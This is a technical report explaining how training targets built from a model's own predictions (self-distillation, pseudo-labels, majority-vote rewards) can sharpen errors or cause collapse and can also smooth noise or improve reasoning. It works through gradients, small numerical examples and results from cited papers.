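# Risks of training targets built from a model's own current predictions

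## How a model's own prediction becomes its training target

Training a machine-learning model usually means comparing its prediction with a correct answer from an outside source, such as a person's label on a photograph or the next word of a web page, and then adjusting the model to bring its prediction closer to that answer. Many newer methods have no outside answer, so they use a self-target, which is a training target computed from the model's own current predictions.

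Much of the interest in training models on their own predictions is due to cost. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, point out that solutions written by people are expensive, and that the usual substitutes need either a stronger model or a program that checks every answer. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, review just one branch of the work on language models and report that it includes more than two hundred papers.

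Researchers disagree about whether training a model on its own predictions makes them better or only more confident. Some methods remove an unwanted answer from a model's prediction and train the model on what remains, and researchers also disagree about whether this removes the knowledge or only stops the model from showing it. Both disputes start from the same short calculation.

### Prediction minus target

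In this report, a model is a function that takes an input and assigns a probability to each option in a fixed list. An image classifier's options are labels, and a language model's are tokens, the words and word fragments in its vocabulary. Qwen3, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba used in much of this research, has a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens. To write text, a language model draws one token from this probability distribution, appends it to the text so far and predicts again.

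The model first computes a raw score for each option, its logit. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities p by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The target is also a distribution, q, over the options. An ordinary label puts all the probability on one option, while a soft target spreads it over several, and the way it is spread carries information. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gives the example of a classifier that sees a picture of a BMW and assigns a tiny probability to "garbage truck", but a far smaller one to "carrot".

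Cross-entropy is the standard measure of how badly p fits q:

L = −Σ_i q_i log p_i

Cross-entropy is large when the model's distribution p gives little probability to options that the target q favours. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(q‖p) = Σ_i q_i log(q_i/p_i), equals the cross-entropy minus the entropy of q, which measures how spread out q is. KL is zero only when p and q match. While q is fixed, its entropy is constant, so the two measures have the same gradient. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses this to treat ordinary pre-training, fine-tuning and several kinds of self-training as the same process with different targets.

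The gradient is the list of slopes that training follows downhill. Putting the softmax into the cross-entropy, and remembering that q sums to one, gives

L = −Σ_i q_i z_i + log Σ_j exp(z_j)

The first term has slope −q_i with respect to the logit z_i. The second has slope p_i. Hence

∂L/∂z_i = p_i − q_i

Training raises a logit when the target exceeds the prediction, because the slope of the loss is then negative, and lowers it when the prediction exceeds the target. A language model has one such slope for every vocabulary entry at every position in the text. Backpropagation applies the chain rule layer by layer to compute from these the slope of the loss with respect to each of the model's weights.

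With a self-target, the weights determine both p and q, so an optimizer could narrow the gap between them by changing either one. Programmers prevent this with a stop-gradient, a command that makes the training software treat q as a list of constants. If the target is a plain copy, q = p, then with the stop-gradient every slope is p_i − p_i = 0, and this target doesn't change the model. Without the stop-gradient, the loss is the cross-entropy of p with itself, which is the entropy of p, and minimizing that drives the model towards certainty. Other losses fail differently when the stop-gradient is missing. Robert and Qader give the example of SimSiam, an image-recognition method in which a network learns from a copy of itself. Its accuracy fell to 0.1% when its developers removed the stop-gradient.

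### What a method can do to the prediction

Write T for the operation that a training method applies to the model's prediction. A self-target is then q = T(p), and most of the literature fits five kinds of T, alone or in combination:

- Copy the prediction unchanged.
- Sharpen it: raise each probability to a power above one and rescale so that the results sum to one. Practitioners usually express the power as 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, so a temperature below one sharpens and a temperature above one flattens. At the extreme, the top option takes everything. The model has then assigned itself a label and trains on it as if it were true, which makes it a bootstrapped label, or pseudo-label.
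- Vote: sample several complete answers to a question and treat the most frequent one as correct, either as a label or through a majority-vote reward, which goes to every sampled answer that agrees with the winner.
- Condition on privileged context: let the model predict again with extra text in its input, such as a worked solution, an error message or an instruction.
- Delete and rescale: cut one or more options and scale up the rest until they sum to one. The result is a renormalized self-target.

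Zhang and colleagues combine two of these. They freeze a model and have it write one program for each of about 10,000 programming problems. They sample at an altered temperature, discarding unlikely tokens at each step and rescaling the probabilities of the rest before drawing the next token. Then they fine-tune the model on the raw programs without checking whether any work.

Conditioning on extra context differs from the other operations, which work only from the prediction p that the model has already made. Copying and sharpening keep the options in the same order of likelihood. Deleting options keeps the rest in order, though removing a dominant option can make all the others much more likely. Conditioning can change the order, lifting an option that p nearly rules out above options that p favours. Whether this adds new information depends on where the context came from. A textbook solution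 is outside information, but *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) uses the model's own most frequent answer as the context, so its method is a vote whose result is given to the model as input.

### Why an exact copy changes nothing

If q = p, all the slopes vanish and no weight moves. Most self-training, however, works from sampled text, and a single sample is a crude stand-in for a whole distribution. Suppose the model draws an answer y from p and then trains on y as its label. The slopes from that one draw are not zero. Their average over many draws is:

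E[∇ log p(y)] = Σ_y p(y) · ∇p(y)/p(y) = ∇ Σ_y p(y) = ∇1 = 0

The probabilities sum to one whatever the weights are, so the gradient of their sum is zero. This holds for whole answers as well as single tokens. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) conclude from this in *Temperature, Not Knowledge* that sharpening is not a built-in property of self-training, and Zhang and colleagues likewise describe naive self-training as a fixed point.

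Suppose a model assigns four options probabilities of (0.60, 0.25, 0.10, 0.05). Training it to copy those probabilities gives slopes of (0, 0, 0, 0). If it instead trains on one option drawn from them, the first option comes up 60% of the time and gives slopes of (−0.40, 0.25, 0.10, 0.05), a modest push in that option's favour. The last option comes up 5% of the time and gives slopes of (0.60, 0.25, 0.10, −0.95), a much bigger push in favour of the last option. Over many draws, these pushes cancel on average. For the first option, the average slope is 0.60 × (−0.40) + 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.

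Squaring the probabilities instead gives 0.36, 0.0625, 0.01 and 0.0025, which add up to 0.435, so the rescaled target is about (0.83, 0.14, 0.02, 0.01). This is sharpening at a temperature of 0.5. The slopes are now about (−0.23, 0.11, 0.08, 0.04), so training raises the first logit and lowers the other three every time. The calculation never uses the correct answer, so the same step improves the model if the first option is right and makes it more confidently wrong if it isn't.

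When self-training pushes a model steadily in one direction, the cause must therefore lie in T, the sampling or the optimizer. The last two are easy to overlook. Text-generation software often drops unlikely tokens before sampling, so the samples come from a truncated version of p, and this truncation is itself an operation T. The identity also fails on a second pass over the same answers, because the first pass changed the model and the answers are no longer samples from it. Sumit and colleagues attribute the sharpening in their own experiments to these two practices.

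Even when the average update is zero, individual updates can be noisy. Huang and colleagues show that the variance of the update shrinks only as 1/m, where m is the number of sampled answers. When the model samples afresh from itself at each step, its weights follow a martingale, meaning that their expected next value is their current value, yet the expected entropy can still fall. If entropy, as a function of the weights, curves downwards along the possible updates, then its average over the weights the model might reach is lower than its current value. The model's distribution can therefore narrow even though the updates, on average, favour no particular answer. The theorem assumes this downward curve, but a real network need not have it everywhere.

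### Teacher and student

Distillation began as a way to compress models. Hinton and colleagues trained a small network, the student, to match the output probabilities of a large network or a group of networks, the teacher. Self-distillation uses copies of one model as both teacher and student. If the copies had the same weights and inputs, their predictions would match and the student would learn nothing, so the teacher usually receives context that the student lacks.

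*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model is asked for a Python function that returns the numbers from 1 to n, and writes one that includes n. The feedback is "Don't include n." The same model, rather than a larger one, then acts as the teacher. With the feedback added to its input, it re-scores the answer it has already written, token by token, without writing a new one. Most tokens keep roughly the same probability, but the probability drops for a few around the mistake. The student, a copy of the model that doesn't see the feedback, trains towards the revised distribution.

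A related method, on-policy self-distillation in the narrow sense, gives the teacher a full reference solution instead. In the pass Robert and Qader describe, the student writes an answer of at most 1,024 tokens. The student and teacher copies of the model then each give a probability distribution over the whole vocabulary at each position, which produces two tables of about 1,024 by 150,000 probabilities. The loss adds up the differences between the tables.

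Who writes the answer separates two families of methods. Let s_t stand for the prompt plus the part of the answer written before position t, f for the privileged context and sg for the stop-gradient. The losses, as Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang set them out in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026), are

On-policy, with y written by the student: L = E_y Σ_t KL( p(· | s_t) ‖ sg(p(· | s_t, f)) )

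Off-policy, with y written by the teacher: L = E_y Σ_t KL( sg(p(· | s_t, f)) ‖ p(· | s_t) )

Methods also differ in the order of the two distributions inside the KL, which matters because KL is not symmetric. Forward KL puts the teacher first and penalises the student for giving low probability to anything that has substantial probability under the teacher. The slope on each logit is p_i − q_i, as before. Reverse KL puts the student first and penalises it for putting probability where the teacher has little, which tends to concentrate the student on one of the teacher's high-probability options. The slope then becomes p_i · (log(p_i/q_i) − KL(p‖q)). This is also zero when the two distributions match, so the result about copies still holds. The order doesn't depend on which model writes the answers. For example, the method with the reference solution uses student-written answers with forward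 KL, while Hübotter and colleagues found training more stable with a symmetric mixture of forward and reverse KL.

Off-policy training trains the student to continue text that it might never have written, so it can make mistakes later when continuing its own text. On-policy training fixes this, but it relies on the teacher to judge unfinished answers that may be unfamiliar to it. Huang and colleagues find that on-policy updates are less noisy than off-policy ones when teacher and student are close, but can be arbitrarily noisier when they are far apart.

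### Frozen and moving targets

The remaining choice is when to compute the target. A frozen target is computed once from the starting model. In on-policy methods, the student keeps generating new answers that need new targets, so "frozen" means that the teacher's weights don't change. *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (2026), for example, defines the teacher in the reference-solution method as a frozen copy of the model's initial state. A moving target is computed from the current model at each step.

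There are compromises in between. Guo, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *When Should the Teacher Move?*, compare two of them. One copies the student into the teacher every M steps and leaves the teacher alone in the meantime. The other shifts the teacher a little at every step:

teacher ← (1 − α) · teacher + α · student

This is an exponential moving average, and a larger α makes the teacher follow more closely.

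In the squaring example, a frozen target raises the first option from 0.60 to 0.83, where it stops because the prediction matches the target. If the method instead recomputes the target from the updated model and trains until they match again, the option rises to 0.97 in the second round and 0.999 in the third. (Zhang and colleagues prove that temperatures multiply, so two rounds at 0.5 equal one round at 0.25.) A recomputed target stops changing only when T(p) = p. This is true of every p if T copies the prediction, but if T squares it, either all options with nonzero probability must be tied or one option must be certain. Even the smallest imbalance breaks a tie.

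In self-distillation, the teacher's extra context also supplies a correction, which makes the outcome harder to predict. Guo and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on chemistry questions. When the teacher followed the student at every step, answers grew past 8,000 tokens by step 10 and the run had to stop early. After 100 steps, the test score was 0.697 with a fixed teacher and 0.755 with a teacher refreshed from the student every 50 steps. In a longer run, training with the 50-step refresh broke down at step 189 and finished with a score of zero. The researchers think the refresh had copied the student at a bad moment.

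Other teams disagree on how dangerous it is to update the teacher during training. *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* (2026) reports that on the same 8-billion-parameter model every refresh schedule beat a frozen teacher, including a refresh at each step. In *Denser ≠ Better* (2026), a teacher that alternated between refreshing and freezing also beat a frozen one, though only by 72.94% to 71.88% on average over five benchmarks. Some advantage from refreshing is expected, because a frozen teacher falls behind as the student improves. But refreshing at every step ruined one run and helped another, which suggests that the schedule alone does not determine the outcome and that the context or some other part of the recipe matters a good deal.

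*Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* compares frozen and live teachers on 390 mathematics problems. The model scored 72.1 when its teacher was a frozen snapshot and 0.0 when the teacher was live. Within five steps of the live run, the loss and gradient had both fallen to exactly zero, while every answer ran to the length limit without reaching a result. The loss was zero because it measures only how far two copies of the model disagree, and by then they agreed completely.

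## The case that self-made targets confirm errors and end in collapse

Critics of self-targets regard the failed run with the live teacher as the natural result of training that measures only whether a model agrees with itself. If a model gives the same probabilities on two questions but is right on only one, a self-target computed from those probabilities strengthens the wrong answer as much as the right one.

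*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) makes the general argument that a successor trained only to match its predecessor's outputs can at best become a faithful copy. Sampling noise or filtering may still make the successor different, but nothing in the objective would make that difference an improvement. If the same model also judges the results, a rising score may only mean that it agrees with itself more often.

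Information theory adds a ceiling. Let M be an unknown fact about the world, D all the evidence the model has learned from, and Y the model after further training on its own outputs. The data-processing inequality then gives

I(M; Y) ≤ I(M; D)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Self-training computes Y from D and from random numbers that have nothing to do with M, so Y can't reveal more about M than D already did.

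This argument applies when the model's own output is the only standard, not to synthetic data in general. A chess program can generate all of its own games because the rules determine who won, and a model can learn from its own proofs if a proof checker rejects the invalid ones. Zenil and colleagues count both as loops with outside correction.

### Labels that a classifier assigns to itself

The practice is older than large language models. Lee (2013), in *Pseudo-Label*, trained a classifier of handwritten digits on between 100 and 3,000 labelled images plus a large pool of unlabelled ones. The method gives each unlabelled image a bootstrapped label, the model's own top class, and recomputes it at every weight update. The loss is

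L = (mean loss on true labels) + α(t) · (mean loss on bootstrapped labels)

In the basic version, the weight α stays at zero for the first 100 passes through the data, then rises steadily to 3 at pass 600. Lee warns that too high a value disturbs learning even on the labelled images. At the end, true labels still carry a quarter of the total weight, however few there are.

The method cut the error rate from 21.89% to 16.15% with 100 labelled images, and from 8.57% to 5.03% with 600. Lee's explanation is that images of one class tend to form a dense cluster, so a good boundary between classes runs through the sparse regions between clusters. Training on bootstrapped labels makes predictions more certain, which moves the boundary out of the dense regions. This helps as long as most of the labels within each cluster are right to begin with.

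Reed, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *Training Deep Neural Networks on Noisy Labels with Bootstrapping*, had a different problem: labels from people that were sometimes wrong or missing. Their target mixes the given label t with the model's current prediction p:

Soft: q_i = β t_i + (1 − β) p_i

Hard: q_i = β t_i + (1 − β) m_i

Here m_i is 1 for the option with the highest predicted probability and 0 for the others. If a label conflicts with the labels on many similar images, the model's prediction will tend to disagree with it, and the label then gets less weight in the target. On digits with deliberately scrambled labels, the best β was 0.95 for soft targets and 0.8 for hard ones, so the given label had most of the weight in both cases. Reed and colleagues warn that a learner too sceptical of its labels could become a "delusional agent".

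Under the slope formula p_i − q_i, a soft target with a stop-gradient gives a slope of β(p_i − t_i), which is ordinary training with slightly smaller steps. (Without the stop-gradient, the soft loss also contains an entropy term that rewards certainty, which is how Reed and colleagues interpret it.) The danger comes from the hard target's extra term, (1 − β)(p_i − m_i), which always pushes up whichever option is already ahead. Hard targets also gave better results than soft ones. They raised accuracy on facial emotions from 85.3% to 86.8%, against 85.6% for soft targets, and did better on scrambled digits and on finding people in photographs. But the extra push that let the model overrule a bad label would also have strengthened a bad prediction.

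### Confirmation bias with few true labels

In *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) define confirmation bias as overfitting to incorrect labels that the network itself predicted. When the network trains on a wrong prediction in later passes, it becomes more confident in the error, which makes the error harder to correct.

Their baseline starts with ten passes over the labelled images alone. The network then trains on all the images, and after every pass its latest probabilities become soft labels for the unlabelled ones. One extra loss term stops the network from putting every image in one class. Another steadily pushes each prediction towards a single class, which the soft labels alone would not do.

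Arazo and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixup blends pairs of training examples, using a random weight δ:

x = δ x_a + (1 − δ) x_b,  y = δ y_a + (1 − δ) y_b

The network learns to give intermediate answers for intermediate inputs, which makes it less overconfident. The other remedy is to include at least k true labels in every batch, the small group of examples used for one weight update. With 500 true labels among tens of thousands of images, a batch of 100 would otherwise contain about one true label.

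They began with a toy problem called "two moons", in which 1,000 points form two interlocking crescents and only four points in each crescent have labels. The baseline drew a straight line that ignored the crescents. Mixup bent the boundary to follow them better, and adding a minimum number of true labels improved it further. The main experiments used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which are collections of small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes. The error rates on held-out validation images were:

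| Training method | CIFAR-10, 500 labels | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | CIFAR-100, 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 52.44% | 11.40% | 48.54% |
| Baseline, at least 16 true labels per batch | 35.08% | 10.90% | 46.60% |
| Mixup | 32.10% | 7.16% | 41.80% |
| Mixup, at least 16 true labels per batch | 13.68% | 6.90% | 38.78% |

With 4,000 labels, even the baseline did much better than a network that learned from the labelled images alone, which had an error of 19.26% on CIFAR-10. With 500 labels, the network without bootstrapped labels had an error of 43.64%, so the baseline was apparently worse than ignoring the unlabelled images altogether. (The comparison is rough, because the labels-only networks used heavier data augmentation and their figures come from test images.)

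Arazo and colleagues also report that the network's certainty in its wrong predictions rose dramatically during training, and that both remedies reduced it. More true labels per batch didn't always help. With 500 labels, raising k from 16 to 64 increased the error from 13.68% to 19.40%, perhaps because the network then trained on the same few images too often. How well the remedies worked also depended on the network's architecture. A different architecture still had an error of 29.50% with 500 labels, because it fitted wrong bootstrapped labels and failed to learn the true ones. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and extra colour changes to the images reduced this to 10.94%.

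Arazo and colleagues present bootstrapped labels as a competitive technique once a designer controls the confirmation effect. Their final method reached a test error of 8.80% with 500 labels.

The confirmation of errors gets harder to control quite suddenly as true labels run out. Wen, Pizarro and Williams (2022), in *Training from a Better Start Point*, ran the two-moons problem with 20, 10, 5 and 2 true labels per class, using FlexMatch, a leading method of the time. The bootstrapped labels ended up about equally accurate with 20, 10 or 5 true labels per class, but much less accurate with 2. Most of the damage happened early, and after 25 of the 200 training steps the method corrected few of the remaining errors. Briefly adding better labels from a clustering algorithm helped more at the start of training than later.

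Having many classes can cause similar trouble. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Tuning for Data-Efficient Deep Learning*, tested FixMatch, a related method, on photographs of birds with 15% of the images labelled. As the task grew from 10 species to 200, the accuracy of the bootstrapped labels fell and test accuracy dropped rapidly with it. As a safeguard, FixMatch trains only on labels to which the model gives a probability of at least about 0.95, but this filter lets through the errors about which the model is most confident.

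In *Enhancing Self-Training Methods*, Radhakrishnan, Davis and colleagues (2023) found that students sometimes scored lower than the teacher that labelled their data. On CIFAR-100, the teacher scored 63.9%, while its students scored 59.24% with hard labels and 62.24% with soft ones. On CIFAR-10, where the teacher was more accurate, the students outscored it with either kind of label. Students that started from the earlier model's weights instead of from scratch avoided the drop on CIFAR-100, reaching 65.86%.

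### How a narrow lead becomes certainty

A small calculation shows the confirmation effect without any neural network. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives one of them probability p. Draw three answers, take the majority as the label, and refit the model so that its new probability equals the chance of winning that vote. The answer wins if all three samples agree on it, with probability p³, or if exactly two do, with probability 3p²(1 − p). The new probability is therefore

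p′ = p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³

If the wrong answer starts at 0.55, five rounds take it to about 0.57, 0.61, 0.66, 0.74 and 0.83. The correct answer falls from 0.45 to 0.17. The change in each round is

p′ − p = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

which is positive whenever p is above one half. The process is slow at first and then speeds up, and it stops only at certainty. A correct answer that starts at 0.55 rises in exactly the same way, so everything depends on which side of one half the model begins. Language models trained on majority votes face the same risk, although they usually draw more samples and have more than two possible answers.

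A fairly small share of true labels can stop errors from reinforcing themselves. If a share a of the targets carries the true label, the wrong answer moves from p to (1 − a)(3p² − 2p³), which is lower than p for every starting point once a exceeds one ninth. This fits the large effect of putting 16 true labels in each batch of 100, although in that experiment the true labels belonged to different images from the errors they helped correct.

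### How small samples destroy variety

A loop can also become certain without voting or sharpening. Suppose each generation of a model draws n samples from its predecessor and adopts their frequencies as its own probabilities. Measure diversity as

D = 1 − Σ_i p_i²

This is the chance that two independent draws from the model differ. Now pick two items from the n samples, with replacement. With probability 1/n, both picks land on the same sample. Otherwise they are independent draws from the old distribution, which differ with probability D. Hence

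E[D_new] = (1 − 1/n) · D_old

With n = 10, ten rounds leave 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the original diversity on average. With n = 1,000, they leave 99%.

When a model trains on fair samples of its own predictions, the expected probability of each option stays the same. But an option with probability q is missing from all n samples with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, and once it is gone, it can't return. A 1% option has a 37% chance of disappearing in a single round of 100 samples. Eventually only one option is left, and each option's chance of being that one equals its original probability. A wrong answer that starts at 0.55 therefore becomes the only option in 55% of runs, while under the majority-of-three rule it does so in every run.

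Biologists call this process genetic drift, the random loss of gene variants in a small population. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) checked the formula in simulation and then compared it with trained networks. Networks that generate sequences lost variety more slowly than the formula predicts, because they gave some probability to items absent from their training data. An image generator lost variety faster, because it favoured its most common outputs. With no real images in its training data, it went from thirty distinct kinds of output to one within fifteen generations.

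### Experiments on language models

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, Nature, 2024) brought these ideas to a wide audience. It defines model collapse as a process in which generated data pollute the training set of the next generation of models. Early on, a model loses information about rare events. Later it settles on a narrow distribution that bears little resemblance to the original. The paper attributes collapse to errors from finite samples, from networks that can't represent the true distribution exactly, and from training procedures that don't find the best fit. All three kinds of error can build up over the generations.

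Their main experiment used OPT-125m, a language model from Meta with 125 million parameters, and wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia text. They fine-tuned the model on the real text, gave it each 64-token block as a prompt and had it write the next 64 tokens. This produced an artificial dataset as large as the original, on which they trained the next generation, and so on for nine generations. They scored every generation on real text by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that would give the same uncertainty, so lower is better. The first model's perplexity was 115 before fine-tuning and 34 after. In later generations, training with no original data raised perplexity by 20 to 28 points, while keeping a random 10% of the original data raised it only slightly.

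The text also got worse. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the first model wrote about architecture, but by the ninth generation the model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Shumailov and colleagues tried penalising repetition, but this pushed the models into less likely wording and roughly doubled the perplexity.

This is good evidence that a closed loop can degrade a language model, but it doesn't isolate the effect of finite sampling. The text was generated with beam search, which keeps the five most probable partial continuations at each step instead of drawing tokens at random. This favours likely text, which is a form of sharpening. The model was also very small by today's standards.

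*Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* (Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test on two OLMo-2 models, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Their training text is public, so the researchers could measure how well a model still predicted it. In each of three rounds, a model generated a billion tokens and then continued its pre-training on them. It generated each text either without a prompt or from 3 or 64 tokens of real text.

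No version improved the average score across six benchmarks. After three rounds, the smaller model had fallen from 59.9 to between 58.4 and 59.0, and the larger one from 65.3 to between 63.1 and 63.6. Perplexity on the original training text rose from 11.0 to about 12 for the smaller model and from 9.6 to just over 10 for the larger, though in one case it improved slightly after the first round before getting worse. The researchers also had the smaller model generate three times as much text and kept the third with low, medium or high perplexity, but the best of these filters only matched the starting score.

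A control run suggests that the generated text, not the training settings, caused the decline. A billion tokens of real text from a later stage of OLMo-2's training raised the smaller model's average to 60.6. The larger model stayed at 65.3 on the same text, so for that model the control shows only that real text didn't lower its average.

The cause of the decline is less clear. With a billion tokens per round, the finite-sampling formula predicts almost no loss of overall diversity in three rounds, and Nakamura and colleagues found no consistent relationship between the diversity of the generated text and benchmark scores. Lower quality seems a better explanation than loss of variety. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, compared unprompted text from the smaller model with the original training text and chose the original 86% of the time in the first round and 98% in the third. Nakamura and colleagues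 conclude that collapse is inherent to naive self-training, and that reported successes depend on outside intelligence that people build into the process. Still, a fall of one or two points is much milder than output that degenerates into lists of jackrabbits, and three rounds can't show how far the decline would go.

### What the argument assumes

The confirmation effect requires a target that sharpens the model's predictions, such as a hard label, a vote or a filter that keeps only confident answers. The model drifts towards a single answer only if the samples are small relative to the number of rounds and no fresh data restores the answers that have been lost. If a model matches its own full probabilities, or trains on a very large fair sample of its outputs, these two calculations predict little or no change.

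Both calculations also treat each question separately, whereas a network uses the same weights for all of them. Learning the right label for one image can therefore correct a wrong label on a similar image. Lee's clusters and Reed's mixed targets depend on this, and it weakens the argument based on two questions with identical probabilities. The two questions may have the same target, but what the network learns from other examples conflicts with a wrong answer more often than with a right one.

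The information ceiling also leaves some room for improvement. Zenil and colleagues stress that the data-processing inequality limits how much information is present but doesn't determine how much of it a learner with finite computing power can use. A large number fully determines its prime factors, yet finding them can take enormous computation. Similarly, a model's training data may contain good evidence against the answer it rates most likely, even if its predictions don't yet reflect that evidence. Further computation could let the model use it without any new information from outside.

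## The case that self-made targets improve a model

Self-made targets can improve a model even when they give it no new information. Training on its own predictions can smooth out noise the model picked up from its labels. It can also make the model reliable on problems it already solves some of the time. If the teacher's input includes a solution or an error message, training can teach the model to do unaided what it could otherwise do only with that help in its prompt.

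### Smoothing away noise

*Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space* (Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett, 2020) analyses a loop in which a model learns from true labels, its predictions on the same inputs become the labels for a fresh model, and the process repeats. Researchers had often found that the second model did better on new data than the first, even though the loop adds no information about the task. Nobody had a rigorous explanation for this improvement.

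The analysis concerns kernel regression, a way of fitting a smooth function to data points. The method looks for the smoothest function whose mean squared error on the labels is at most some tolerance ε. The labels can be split into components, each of which is a pattern of highs and lows across the training points. Fitting multiplies each component by

d / (c + d)

where c is the strength of the smoothness penalty and d measures how easily a smooth function can reproduce the pattern. Gentle patterns have a large d. Jagged ones, which only a wiggly curve can follow, have a small d. If the truth is smooth, the jagged components are mostly noise, so shrinking them removes more noise than signal.

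Every round of self-distillation applies the factor again. Take c = 1, a well-supported component with d = 10 and a weakly supported one with d = 0.5. The share of each that survives is:

| Number of fits | d = 10 | d = 0.5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (true labels only) | 0.91 | 0.33 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.11 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.04 | 20.3 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.004 | 151 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.00002 | 22,800 |

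After three fits, the weak component is nearly gone, while three quarters of the strong one remains. If the weak component was noise, the model has improved. By the tenth fit, no noise is left to remove and more than 60% of the strong component is gone, so the model underfits.

A single fit with a heavier penalty can't produce the same effect. As c grows, the ratio between the two components approaches 10/0.5 = 20 but never exceeds it, and the ratio in the third fit is already higher than that. Mobahi and colleagues make the same point about early stopping, which they analyze as accepting a larger error in one fit. When they tested this on neural networks, the networks stopped at the same training loss as the self-distilled ones had different test accuracy.

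In the actual procedure, c changes from round to round. The labels shrink but the tolerance ε doesn't, so the same absolute error becomes a larger share of what remains, and the penalty tends to grow. Eventually a function that equals zero everywhere falls within the tolerance, and every later round returns zero. Mobahi and colleagues prove that this collapse always happens, but not before (r − 1)/κ rounds, where r is the typical size of the original labels divided by the typical error allowed, and κ is the largest d divided by the smallest. In the example κ is 20, so guaranteeing five rounds would require labels about 100 times as large as the error. Real runs may last longer than the bound guarantees.

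The benefit comes from imperfect copying, because each student starts from scratch and the smoothness penalty pulls it away from its target. This is consistent with the result that an exact copy changes nothing. If ε is zero, the model reproduces its labels perfectly and every round gives the same model.

Mobahi and colleagues repeatedly refit a model to its own predictions. In a toy example with eleven noisy points from a sine curve, the fit improved, then became too flat, and collapsed after four fits. They then ran more than ten rounds with image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Accuracy on the original training labels fell over the rounds, while test accuracy rose and then declined. Earlier studies had stopped after one or two rounds, which is probably why they saw only the improvement.

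Dang, Patil and Rinaldo (2026), in *Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression*, take up a case in which the original training data are no longer available. The student fits the teacher's predictions on fresh, unlabelled inputs, and the final prediction is a mixture:

(1 − ξ) · teacher + ξ · student

Let R_T and R_S be the mean squared errors of teacher and student, and C the average product of their errors. Write D = R_T + R_S − 2C, which is the mean squared difference between their predictions. The best weight and the error it gives are

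ξ* = (R_T − C)/D,  R* = R_T − (R_T − C)²/D

So the best mixture beats the teacher unless R_T equals C. Dang and colleagues prove that in high-dimensional ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large coefficients, the two are almost never equal, whatever penalties the teacher and student use. The student can help even when it is worse than the teacher. If R_T = 1, R_S = 1.2 and C = 1.05, the student's best weight is −0.5 and the mixture's error is 0.975. The student is roughly a more heavily shrunk version of the teacher, so a negative weight undoes excess shrinkage. On a public dataset about blog posts, the best mixture beat both models even when the fresh inputs were random numbers.

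But the weight has to be chosen, and Dang and colleagues show that a small set of new labelled examples is enough to do this, while unlabelled data and the teacher's outputs are not. Without the mixing step, the student may be much worse than its teacher, and more unlabelled data may not help. For logistic regression, which assigns inputs to one of two classes, they prove the weaker result that a mixture can beat both the teacher and the student.

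### Drawing out what the model half knows

Suppose a language model solves a problem in 40% of its attempts and scatters its errors over many different answers. The correct answer is then the most common one, and a vote will usually find it. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, turn that vote into a training signal. Their method, test-time reinforcement learning, trains a model on the test questions themselves, without their answers:

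1. The model writes 64 answers to a question.
2. A program extracts the final result from each one and takes the most frequent result as the label.
3. Each answer that agrees with the label earns a reward of 1, and every other answer earns 0.
4. A reinforcement-learning algorithm updates the weights, using 32 of the 64 answers.
5. On the next pass through the questions, the updated model votes again, so the label can change.

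The algorithm in step 4 is usually Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It compares each reward r_i with the others for the same question:

A_i = (r_i − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

Training makes answers with a positive A_i more likely and the rest less likely. If 12 of the 32 answers match the label, each of those 12 gets an A_i of about +1.29 and each of the others about −0.77. If all 32 match, they all get the same A_i, so the question has no effect.

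Zuo and colleagues tested the method on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics, scored 46.7% before training and 83.4% after, averaged over 16 attempts per problem. When the model always chose its most likely next token, its score rose from 50.6% to 84.2%. Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of the model, trained on 3.1 million labelled examples, scored 83.6%. On the 2024 AIME, a much harder competition, the model's average rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

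Voting raises scores even without training, so training on votes should be compared with voting alone. *Label-free steering* (2026) reports both, under slightly different test conditions. On MATH-500, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model scored 56.0% before training and 65.5% with voting, while several versions trained on votes scored between 75.7% and 83.8%. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B gained less from training compared with voting alone. It scored 73.4% with voting, and its trained versions scored between 69.3% and 77.0%. On a test of visual logic, one trained version scored below the untrained model.

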